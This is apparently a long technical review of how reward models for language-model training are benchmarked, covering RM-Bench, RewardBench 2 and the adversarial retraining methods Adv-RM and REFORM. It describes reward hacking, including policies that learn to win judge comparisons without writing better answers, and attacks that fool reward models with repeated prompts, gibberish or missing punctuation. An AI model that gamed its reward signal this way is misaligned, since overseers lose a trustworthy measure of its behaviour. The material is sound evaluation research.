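| Better judgment, same bonus: μ = 1.0, b = 0.8 | 96% | 84% | 58% | 79% |
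| Reversed bonus: μ = 0.5, b = −0.8 | 38% | 69% | 90% | 66% |

Removing the bonus raises Hard accuracy by 31 points but average accuracy by only 3, because Easy accuracy falls by 21. The model loses its bias without getting better at judging quality. This is still useful, because a policy in training would have exploited the bias. Doubling the mean quality margin raises Hard accuracy by only 20 points but average accuracy by 14, because the model gets better at judging answers.

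The model with the best Hard score in the table, 90%, is just as biased as the starting point, but toward plain answers. Anyone who chose a reward model on Hard accuracy alone would pick it. Normal accuracy measures how well a model judges content, and the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy measures how strongly style affects its judgments and in which direction.

The formulas are crude. For instance, they give every style difference the same bonus, although concise and Markdown answers differ more than the other combinations do. Their predictions are still fairly close to real scores. The Easy and Hard scores of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B imply a mean of about 0.57 and a bonus of about 0.66. From that mean, the formula predicts a Normal accuracy of 72%, compared with an actual 74.7%.

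SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct shows the reversed bias, a preference for plain answers. It scored 57.5% on Easy, 67.6% on Normal and 69.4% on Hard. Its Hard score was the highest among the 20 models with the best overall results, although it ranked fourteenth overall. The bias lowered its accuracy most on harmful prompts, where it ranked the refusal above the harmful answer 46.7% of the time when the refusal had the richer style and 95.7% of the time on the same prompts when the harmful answer did.

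Attempts to remove style bias show the same patterns. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* tests an existing correction on two scalar reward models, FsfairX and the smaller GRM. The correction estimates how much of each score depends on length alone and subtracts that part. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B with more weight on some training pairs. In *AdaJudge*, Miao, Liang and Du (2026) changed how the reward model turns its internal states into a score, so that it combines several summaries of the whole answer instead of reading only the last token.

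| Change | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length correction, GRM | 86.7 → 69.5 | 71.5 → 70.2 | 45.7 → 67.0 | 68.0 → 68.9 |
| Length correction, FsfairX | 88.4 → 59.6 | 75.7 → 74.1 | 49.8 → 80.1 | 71.3 → 71.3 |
| New pair weights, Gemma 2 9B | 87.6 → 73.6 | 70.6 → 69.1 | 42.4 → 56.6 | 66.9 → 66.4 |
| AdaJudge, Phi-3.5-mini | 79.1 → 92.2 | 60.2 → 66.0 | 34.7 → 21.1 | 58.0 → 59.8 |

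The length correction worked almost perfectly on GRM, where the result closely resembles the "no style bonus" row of the illustration. On FsfairX it overcorrected. Hard accuracy rose by 30 points, but the gap between Easy and Hard went from 39 points in favor of the richer style to 20 points in favor of the plainer one. A milder correction, subtracting 0.001 points per character, gave FsfairX a Hard score of only 59.6% but a better average (73.0%).

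The new pair weights removed more than half of the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs but barely changed average accuracy. Accuracy on Normal pairs fell slightly, so there is no sign that the model became better at judging content.

AdaJudge had a different effect on Phi-3.5-mini. The average rose by 1.8 points and Normal accuracy by 5.8, but Hard accuracy fell by 13.6. The model judged content better but also relied much more on style. On two larger Qwen3 models, AdaJudge raised Hard accuracy by 8 to 9 points, so the drop isn't inherent to the method. The average alone doesn't show the drop on Phi-3.5-mini, and the Hard score alone overstates the benefit of the length correction on FsfairX.

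Some researchers nevertheless use only the Hard cells. *BiasReducer* does so, alongside two other tests of bias, but its Hard score alone can't show whether a model has become neutral or has started to favor plain answers. *SteerRM* (2026) reports the other groups as well. Its method suppresses internal features linked to formatting, without retraining. On a Gemma-based reward model, it raised Hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%, while Normal accuracy stayed essentially the same and the average rose slightly. This modest gain is clearly a reduction in bias.

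### Other ways of producing a score

Liu and colleagues also asked whether a different kind of reward model would handle these pairs better. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The trained policy can still serve as a reward model, because its probabilities imply a score:

r(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)

Here π is the policy after training and π_ref is the reference model, usually the policy before training. An answer scores highly if training made it more likely. The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt.

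For a fair comparison, they used DPO models and scalar reward models from the same family, trained on the same four datasets. The DPO models had the higher overall score every time, by 2.0 to 5.3 points. Their detailed results look less uniform:

| Training data | Scalar model: Easy / Normal / Hard | DPO model: Easy / Normal / Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs | 69.2 / 61.4 / 49.7 | 53.6 / 63.0 / 69.6 |
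| Stack Exchange | 86.7 / 60.3 / 23.7 | 79.5 / 63.0 / 37.2 |
| Nectar | 61.5 / 55.5 / 45.4 | 86.7 / 64.3 / 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0 / 54.2 / 15.5 | 82.8 / 60.2 / 29.5 |

Normal accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 8.8 points, which supports the view that DPO models judge content somewhat better. But style bias shrank on Stack Exchange and Chatbot Arena, grew a great deal on Nectar, and reversed on the Anthropic data. All of these models are also weak, with Normal accuracy of 64% or less.

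Without the reference model, the overall scores of the DPO models fell to between 44.6% and 54.4%, below the scalar models on every dataset. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model accounts for the advantage of DPO. Dropping it would hurt because the score then becomes the log-probability of the entire answer, which goes down with every token, so long answers lose points merely for being long.

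Another approach, used by Nemotron-340B-Reward, is to score correctness and verbosity separately to keep length from affecting the correctness score. Liu and colleagues plotted both scores for the concise and the detailed plain-text answers. Right answers got higher correctness scores than wrong ones at both lengths only in safety. In math and code, the scores of right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. A separate correctness score doesn't help if the model can't detect the mistake, and Nemotron was right on only about 60% of math and code pairs with matched styles.

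RM-Bench can also miss biases, since it varies only length and Markdown. Liu and colleagues noticed that one of their 13-billion-parameter models strongly preferred answers containing only code. The model scored 56.0% on the Hard code pairs and 45.3% on the Easy ones, so this bias helps it on the Hard pairs.

### Scores from different papers

Published RM-Bench scores for the same reward model don't always agree. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B has a Hard accuracy of 50.2% in the RM-Bench paper and 56.9% in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper by Liu and colleagues. The difference probably comes from how the two teams averaged. The detailed results in the RM-Bench paper make it possible to recompute the score in several ways:

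| Way of averaging | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|
| Four domains count equally, and so do the two kinds of safety prompt | 50.2% |
| Four domains count equally, with the safety items pooled | 51.0% |
| Every item counts equally | 56.7% |
| Figure in the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper | 56.9% |

The RM-Bench paper's published figure matches the top row. According to Wang and colleagues, the official scoring code pools the safety items, as in the second row. Counting every item equally gives a score within 0.2 points of the Skywork figure if chat has 183 items, and within 0.5 points if it has 129. Item counts matter this much because math and safety make up about 70% of the items but only half of an average over domains, and because reward models do best on safety.

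Two other models fit the same explanation. The RM-Bench paper reports a Hard score of 50.7% for Internlm2-20b-reward, and the Skywork-Reward-V2 paper reports 62.8%. Counting items equally gives 60.8% or 62.3%, depending on the number of chat items. For FsfairX, the RM-Bench paper reports 43.3% and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* reports 49.8%. Counting items equally gives 50.3%. Small differences remain, so the teams may also have formatted the inputs differently or used slightly different versions of the data.

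Even a single table may combine two ways of averaging. The Skywork-Reward-V2 paper lists the same scores for Nemotron-340B-Reward as the RM-Bench paper, including 56.1% on Hard. Weighting all items equally would have given about 58.6%. The table shows Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B ahead of Nemotron on Hard, 56.9% to 56.1%, but Nemotron leads under either method when both models' scores are averaged the same way.

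The two published scores for Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B differ by 6.7 points, more than the 5.7 points that SteerRM gained on its Gemma model. A gain of that size is therefore meaningful only if the scores before and after come from the same evaluation.

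## RewardBench 2: four-way choices, and whether test scores predict results in use

RM-Bench controls the style of its answers, but most of its prompts come from public test sets, some of which developers also use to evaluate policies. Malik and colleagues mostly collected new prompts for RewardBench 2, and about 70% of the prompts are unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They made sure that no prompts overlapped with twenty common evaluations, and cut about 3,000 candidates to 1,865.

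Except in one domain, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones. The reward model succeeds only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing gives 25%. The six domains get their wrong answers in different ways:

| Domain | Prompts | What is wrong with the wrong answers | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, some natural and some made on request | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet must agree |
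| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break one constraint, such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tests the constraint, and people check the rest |
| Math | 183 | Wrong result | Comparison with the models' majority answer, then a manual check of every item |
| Safety | 450 | They comply where the model should refuse | GPT-4o with a rubric, then a manual check of every item |
| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | Manual check of the method, not of every item |
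| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to a question that has many right ones | Manual |

In the Focus domain, as in LLMBar, the wrong answers respond to a related but different question. One prompt asks for the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss the bomb's effects on international relations, the environment and public opinion. For precise instruction following, one language model writes all four answers to a prompt. With answers from different models, it would be unclear whether a poor answer that obeys the constraint should beat a good one that ignores it.

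Malik and colleagues also built versions of the Factuality domain from natural errors only and from requested errors only. Reward models did worst on the natural ones. The chat errors in RM-Bench were all requested, so they may be easier to spot than mistakes in real answers. The agreement check on Factuality removed about 30% of the items, probably including some with wrong labels and some with errors too subtle for one of the two judges.

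Ties tests whether a reward model gives similar scores to equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. The score combines two conditions. Every right answer must score above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a model gives "red" 5.0, "green" 3.5 and "brown" 3.0. It meets the first condition but fails the second, because the two right answers are 1.5 points apart and "brown" is only 0.5 below "green". A policy trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from "green" to "red" than from "brown" to "green".

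The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts.

### Why scores fell by 20 points

Much of the 20-point drop in scores from RewardBench to RewardBench 2 comes from the four-way format. If its errors were independent, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the correct answer above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time (0.9³).

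Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, ran three established models on both benchmarks, and also split the RewardBench 2 items into pairs. These figures leave out Ties:

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 as pairs | RewardBench 2 with four answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion parameters | 97.6% | 95.0% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-32B as judge | 86.8% | 82.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-8B as judge | 77.8% | 75.8% | 67.5% |

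The new pairs lowered these models' scores by 2 to 4 points, and choosing among four answers lowered them by another 7 to 10. So the pairs are only slightly harder on average. The four-way format is still useful because it leaves more room to tell strong models apart.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest score in the original results, 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on Focus but only 66.3% on precise instruction following, a category in which only three of the 21 leading models exceeded 55%. In a June 2026 comparison, *Skill-RM* reports the same overall score for the Skywork model and 82.3% for Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, a language model that judges by written criteria.

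*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer language models as judges. The items were split into pairs and Ties was dropped, so guessing gives 50%. The chat version of GPT-5 got 93.4%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning 93.1%, and Gemini 3 Pro 92.0%. Nandakishore's 95.0% for the Skywork model, a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters, is roughly comparable, so it did about as well as these much larger judges. The judges all date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

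Scores in the two formats are easy to confuse. For example, the generative reward model RRM-32B scores 70.1% in the *Skill-RM* table and 88.5% on Lai and colleagues' pairs.

### Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning

Pan and colleagues say the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and downstream performance is poorly understood. Malik and colleagues tested it for the two main uses of a reward model and got sharply different results for each.

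RewardBench 2 also tests whether its scores predict results in best-of-N selection. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a Llama model trained on example answers but without reinforcement learning, wrote 16 answers to each prompt. The prompts came from seven evaluations covering math, code, factual knowledge, instruction following and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest. The quality of the picks correlated with the RewardBench 2 score at 0.87, and the Factuality domain was the best single predictor.

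RewardBench 2 deliberately used a fairly weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got most of their 16 answers right and left the reward models little to choose between. The 0.87 correlation therefore holds where the answers vary in quality, and it probably overstates how much the choice of reward model matters for a strong language model.

RewardBench 2 trained the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for RLHF. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table groups the reward models by how they relate to the policy. The last two columns come from different sets of tasks, so scores are comparable only within a column.

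| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training prompts | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

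The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but the policies trained with them barely improved. The model that scored 72.9 on RewardBench 2 produced a policy that scored 54.5, which was 0.4 points above its starting score. Within the first group, a 19-point difference on the benchmark made almost no difference to the policy.

The correlation over all 17 models hides this. It is 0.72, calculated from the published scores, but falls to 0.21 without the worst reward model. That model scored 6.1 after its developers flipped preference labels in its training data.

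Malik and colleagues conclude that the reward model should share the policy's lineage. This requirement is narrow, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model and differ only in their later training. In a separate test, the team found that reward models slightly favor the outputs of their own base model. This might explain the weaker policies, but they didn't show that it does. The evidence is also limited to three reward models and one policy. They advise copying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model and applying it to one's own model, instead of downloading the highest-scoring one.

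Like RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and RewardBench failed to predict the results of PPO. Over the same 17 models, RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.96 with RM-Bench scores and 0.97 with RewardBench scores.

### How little four reward models can show

Liu and colleagues report a better result for RM-Bench, on a much smaller sample. They compared four scalar reward models, each trained on 60,000 pairs from a different dataset, with the four policies trained against them using PPO. The policies' results on math, code and safety tasks had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the reward models' RM-Bench scores, compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for their RewardBench scores.

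The p-values are consistent with 12 data points (four reward models times three task areas). If those points were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to show which benchmark predicts better. The points also aren't independent, because each reward model appears three times. With only four independent points, a correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level.

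Liu and colleagues also chose the measure by domain, using Hard accuracy for math and safety but Normal accuracy for code, arguing that code answers share a similar style. That argument is reasonable, but with so few data points, a different choice could have changed the result noticeably. They warn that the correlation may not hold for other base models or training algorithms.

When the evaluation corrected for length and Markdown, scores fell less for policies whose reward models had higher Hard accuracy in chat. This narrower finding rests on the same four models, but it is more plausible because the benchmark measures the same bias that the policy would pick up.

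*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), another small study, tests whether reward models can follow individual preferences. It found weak links between test scores and results in use. Its scores had rank correlations of 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results, while scores on two older datasets had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. All these coefficients match whole multiples of 1/35, as they would if the study ranked six reward models.

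### Equal scores, opposite policies

Lai and colleagues found a pair of judges that the benchmarks could not tell apart. One was Qwen3-14B, a general language model prompted as a judge, and the other was RRM-32B, which its developers had trained specifically for judging. Their pairwise accuracy was almost identical on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
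| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2% | 65.1% |

They then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The judge compared each answer from the policy with a reference answer from another model, and the policy received +1 for winning and −1 otherwise. Answers much longer than the reference also got −1. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests. The one trained with RRM-32B learned to win comparisons without writing better answers, and its scores collapsed on general, science, coding and instruction-following tasks.

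Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro check the reasons behind each judge's correct verdicts against a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, RRM-32B gave an unsound reason for 36.7% of its correct verdicts, compared with 20.1% for Qwen3-14B. For example, a judge might correctly choose a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but only because the reply uses bullet points. A policy trained with that judge could learn to add bullet points instead of offering comfort.

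Lai and colleagues propose a fidelity score, the share of pairs where a judge gets both the verdict and the reason right. Across the judges they used for training, this score had a correlation of 0.924 with the policy's results, compared with 0.382 for accuracy on RewardBench 2. Some of those judges came from their own training method, which rewards sound reasons as well as correct verdicts.

These correlations depend heavily on RRM-32B. Without it, the correlations recalculated from the published averages for the other six judges are 0.66 for accuracy and 0.81 for the fidelity score. With six points, that difference is too small to settle which measure is better. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and later used them for checking, which may explain why it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons (1.7%). Its decisions did agree well with a human check of 53 verdicts (F1 score of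 0.90, where 1 is perfect).

The collapse is still strong evidence that judges with equal accuracy can produce different results. But it comes from a single comparison, and the judges differed in size and training as well as in the quality of their reasons.

### Testing reward models where they disagree

Two reward models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes, and a fixed test set may contain few of the pairs on which they differ. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, search for such pairs:

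1. Take 1,000 prompts, rewritten from six public benchmarks so that reward models are less likely to have seen them.
2. Collect five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Score every answer with ten reward models, and rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
4. For every two reward models A and B, compute D = |margin of A − margin of B| for each pair of answers, and keep the ten pairs with the largest D.
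5. Have Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each of the 450 pairs this yields.
6. Count a win when one reward model agrees with Claude and the other doesn't, then turn the wins into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model.

For example, if A prefers the first answer by 0.4 and B prefers the second by 0.3, D is 0.7. Labelling every pair of answers would take 10,000 judgments instead of 450.

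The ranking changed drastically. Of the ten reward models, seven also appear among the leading models on RewardBench 2:

| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | Agreement with Claude on the selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 24.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.4% | 37.6% |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 76.7% | 74.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 75.8% | 91.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 26.0% |
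| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 73.9% | 49.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 73.1% | 44.1% |

The best model on RewardBench 2 came last of all ten. For these seven, the rank correlation between the two columns is −0.32.

Five runs with different prompts and answers gave almost the same ranking. On a sample of 200 selected pairs, Claude agreed with the majority of three human researchers 94.5% of the time, and two other language models agreed with the majority nearly as often.

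Agreement with Claude measures how a reward model does compared with the other models on their most extreme disagreements. When two reward models choose different answers, exactly one of them agrees with Claude, so agreement averages about 50% over the ten models however good they are. The Skywork model's 24.9% therefore doesn't mean that it is wrong on three quarters of ordinary pairs.

The rescaling may also have put some models at a disadvantage. A single extreme score widens a model's range and shrinks all its other margins. The pairs with the largest D are then mostly those where the rival has a very large margin, and judgments with large margins tend to be right. This could explain part of the Skywork result, but Luo and colleagues didn't test it. They also didn't train policies with the ten models, so it is unknown whether their ranking predicts downstream performance better than RewardBench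 2 does.

### A policy that searches for errors

A fixed test set is good at screening out bad reward models. In Malik and colleagues' PPO experiments, the three Tulu-based reward models that scored 42% or less all trained worse policies than the nine that scored above 49%. Among those nine, the score did not predict which reward models would train better policies.

One reason is that errors differ in how much they affect training. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyze this mathematically. In their simplest case, training raises an answer's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

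π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Here π(y) is the probability that the policy currently writes answer y, r(y) is the answer's reward, and V is the policy's average reward. Suppose the reward model overrates an answer with probability 0.001 and scores it 0.9 above average. Its rate is 0.0009. An answer with probability 0.2 that scores only 0.1 above average has a rate of 0.02, about 22 times as high. A large error on an answer that the policy almost never writes may therefore do little harm. Some errors even help, because underrating a mediocre but common answer can keep the policy from getting stuck on it.

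Pairwise accuracy counts all these errors equally. Shang and colleagues built versions that weight each error by its expected harm. These usually predicted the results of RLHF better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation could still be weak.

Rare errors can also become harmful during training. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards on improbable answers hardly change the policy, but the probability below which this guarantee holds shrinks exponentially as training continues.

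An example with invented numbers shows why a fixed test set can miss these errors. Suppose that one answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that the reward model vastly overrates. RewardBench 2 has about 7,000 answers outside Ties, so on average it would contain fewer than one such answer. In best-of-16 selection, the phrase would occur on 0.16% of prompts, and the user would get a bad answer each time. In a reinforcement learning run that samples a million answers, it would occur about 100 times even if the policy never changed. But the policy does change, because each time the phrase is rewarded, the policy becomes more likely to write it again. The test answers stay the same, so the reward model's accuracy on them doesn't change while the policy gets worse.

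## Adv-RM and REFORM: finding a reward model's errors and retraining on them

Adv-RM and REFORM search for a reward model's errors before a policy in training finds them. Both use the reward model's own scores to generate answers that it misjudges, turn those answers into new preference pairs, and retrain the reward model on them. Adv-RM uses a second reward model to establish that a high-scoring answer is actually bad, while REFORM uses the policy that wrote the answer.

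### Ensembles, the earlier remedy

Before these methods, the usual defense was an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. An answer that exploits a quirk of one model should get ordinary scores from the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea by pretraining the language model T5 five times with different random seeds, then fine-tuning each copy five times on the same data. The 25 resulting reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. But when each chose the best of 16 answers, models from different pretraining runs picked different answers more than half the time.

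Combining five reward models worked better than using one, especially when the five came from different pretraining runs, but it did not eliminate reward hacking. Dialogue policies still overused formulaic answer formats, and policies trained for summary quality still wrote summaries that were too long, because all five models had the same bias.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this limit into formulas. Suppose each model's error on an answer is the sum of a part c that all the models share and an independent part u of its own. With J models,

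variance of the error in the average score = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

If the shared error and each model's own error both have a variance of 1, averaging five models reduces the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, and the disagreement is 0.8. If the shared variance is 4, the average has an error variance of 4.2, but the disagreement is still 0.8. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation from the scores alone can reveal the shared error, because the scores would be the same if an answer were better by some amount and every model's error on it were lower by that amount.

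In their own test, averaging five judges raised the share of correct picks among 32 answers to math problems by only 2.8 points over a single judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found that an ensemble made the reward smoother during training, but late in the run the reward still rose while math accuracy fell.

Low disagreement between the models is therefore weak evidence that a score is right, while high disagreement means at least one of them must be wrong.

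### How Adv-RM attacks a reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, train a policy to produce such disagreement. R₁ is the reward model under attack and R₂ is a second reward model, with both sets of scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacking policy solves

maximize E[R₁(x, y) − λ · R₂(x, y)], subject to R₁(x, y) > T(x)

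T(x) is the average score that R₁ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and λ is 8, 10 or 12.

λ is large because the two reward models can disagree about an answer even when both give it a high score. Suppose one answer gets 3 from R₁ and 1 from R₂, while another gets 1 and −1. The gap is 2 in both cases, but only the second answer gets a low score from R₂. With λ = 10, the attacking policy's reward is 3 − 10 = −7 for the first answer and 1 + 10 = 11 for the second. When Bukharin and colleagues weighted the two models equally, the attack's success rate in a simulated setting fell from 93% to 16%.

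The full procedure is as follows:

1. Train the attacking policy with reinforcement learning, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its reward is R₁ − λR₂ if the answer scores above T(x), and R₁ minus a large constant otherwise.
2. Collect the answers it writes during training. Keep those that score above T(x) and whose value of R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers.
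3. Use each of these as the rejected answer in a new pair. The chosen answer is an ordinary one from the starting model that R₁ scores above average.
4. Add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch with the Bradley-Terry loss.
5. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded and Bukharin and colleagues stopped.

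They also attacked three published reward models near the top of RewardBench. An attack counted as successful if the reward model scored the adversarial answer above an ordinary one but the judge preferred the ordinary one. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method, and two language models judged a larger set.

| Reward model | Example of a failure | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
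|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Answer merely repeats the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | No punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in only 13 to 20% of cases. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial answers can fool language-model judges too, which may explain the 24%.

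The Skywork model in the first row had beaten most of the other models in Luo and colleagues' competition, but it gave high scores to answers that only repeated the question. Answers that got undeserved high scores from one of the three models rarely got them from the other two, so a developer would have to run the search separately for each model.

### Does disagreement mean low quality?

Adv-RM labels the new pairs without human annotators, by assuming that an answer is bad if R₁ scores it highly and R₂ does not. Bukharin and colleagues tested this assumption in a simulation, using the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They used it to relabel a preference dataset, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, varying only the order of the training data.

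Disagreement had a correlation of −0.70 with the gold score among answers from the attacking policy but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so it was almost useless for judging the quality of ordinary answers. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding extreme failures, but that subtracting it from the reward throughout policy training, as some ensemble methods do, may mostly add noise.

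The −0.70 correlation is hard to interpret because the paper uses the same symbol for the gap between the two scores and for R₁ − λR₂, and doesn't make clear which one it correlated with quality. If it was R₁ − λR₂, the result depends mainly on R₂, because λ is around 10. It would then show that a low score from the second model indicates a bad answer, which is a weaker claim than that disagreement between the models does. The gold standard for quality is also one of the three reward models that Adv-RM fooled, sometimes with gibberish.

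The human judgments are better evidence. About a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models failed, seemingly mostly because the judges did not find the adversarial answer worse. If the 1,000 training pairs had the same error rate, about 200 would have a wrong or arbitrary label. The actual rate is unknown because the judges checked attacks on the published models, not the training pairs.

A more basic problem is that the search avoids errors that both reward models share. With λ = 10, a bad answer that scores 2 on both models gives the attacking policy a reward of 2 − 20 = −18. A mediocre answer that scores 0.5 on both gives it −4.5, so the policy learns not to write the bad one. Two reward models trained on the same pairs will probably learn similar bonuses for length and formatting, so Adv-RM is unlikely to find the style bias that RM-Bench measures. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge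 that their method can miss errors common to all the models. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agree more when they start from the same pretrained model, as both do in the simulation, so the risk is greatest in that case.

### What retraining changed

In the simulation, the attack succeeded on all 128 test prompts before retraining, under a strict criterion that required a very low gold score. For the reward models trained on real preference data, Bukharin and colleagues report the success rates only in a graph, which shows them falling with each round. All the retrained models had 8 billion parameters, so it is untested whether two rounds would also be enough for the three published models.

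Retraining made later policy training more stable. In the simulation, the best gold score was only slightly higher than with other methods, but it fell much less as training continued. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. It was also more stable than policies trained with ensembles or with RRM, a method that adds answers to unrelated prompts as training data. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the results worse, probably because the pairs resemble one another and the reward model overfits to them.

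On RewardBench, the overall score rose from 83.3% to 84.0% after retraining. Chat Hard rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, which is 13 more correct pairs out of 456, while ordinary chat fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. These changes are small, and Bukharin and colleagues also used RewardBench scores to decide which version of each reward model to keep. So the retrained model probably didn't get worse on ordinary pairs, but there is little evidence that it got better. They did not test it on RM-Bench.

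The whole procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

### REFORM: steering the writing with the reward model

REFORM (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026, *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*) uses two policies to find a reward model's errors. One is trained on the preference data and writes good answers. The other is trained on the same data with the labels flipped and writes bad ones. The reward model then guides both policies toward answers that it scores wrongly, so REFORM needs no second reward model.

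To get a good answer with a low score, REFORM builds the answer one token at a time. At each step it takes the five most probable next tokens, adds each one to the answer so far, and has the reward model score the unfinished text. It favors the token t with the lowest value of

r(x, y + t) − α · log π(t | x, y)

Here y is the answer so far, and the second term keeps the text fluent by favoring tokens that are probable under the policy π. The paper prints a plus sign before this term, which would favor improbable tokens, but its code favors probable ones. To generate a bad answer with a high score, REFORM uses the flipped policy and favors the token with the highest r + α · log π.

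This search requires no list of suspected biases. Pathmanathan and Huang compared it with prompting a large language model to change a named attribute of an answer. The prompting method also found bad answers with high scores, but it mostly failed to find good answers with low scores.

One prompt asks what to put in someone's shampoo bottle as a prank. The three answers scored as follows:

| Answer | Reward |
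|---|---|
| Original chosen answer: glitter, confetti or something similar | 3.23 |
| Original rejected answer: dirt, cat litter or crushed vitamins | 0.73 |
| REFORM's answer: a long, garbled refusal | −3.56 |

REFORM adds a pair that labels the refusal as better than the cat litter answer. That label is correct if harmlessness is all that matters, but the refusal contains nonsense words and doesn't help with a fairly innocent request. To check the labels, Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate how harmful the new answers were compared with the originals. The ratings didn't cover helpfulness, so some of the new pairs may train the reward model to prefer a badly written refusal.

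REFORM applied the search only to the 5% of training pairs with the lowest Bradley-Terry loss, on the view that these are the most influential. The training set grew from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs for Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and from 73,907 to 81,297 for BeaverTails, a safety dataset. Both increases are 10%, or two new pairs for every pair selected. REFORM is supposed to discard new answers that don't reverse the ranking, so either all of them reversed it or these pairs were counted before that step.

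On BeaverTails, the reward model that Pathmanathan and Huang retrained from scratch on the combined data ranked 67.0% of the test pairs correctly. When they instead fine-tuned the existing model on the new pairs alone, accuracy was 51.5%, barely better than guessing.

### Tests of REFORM

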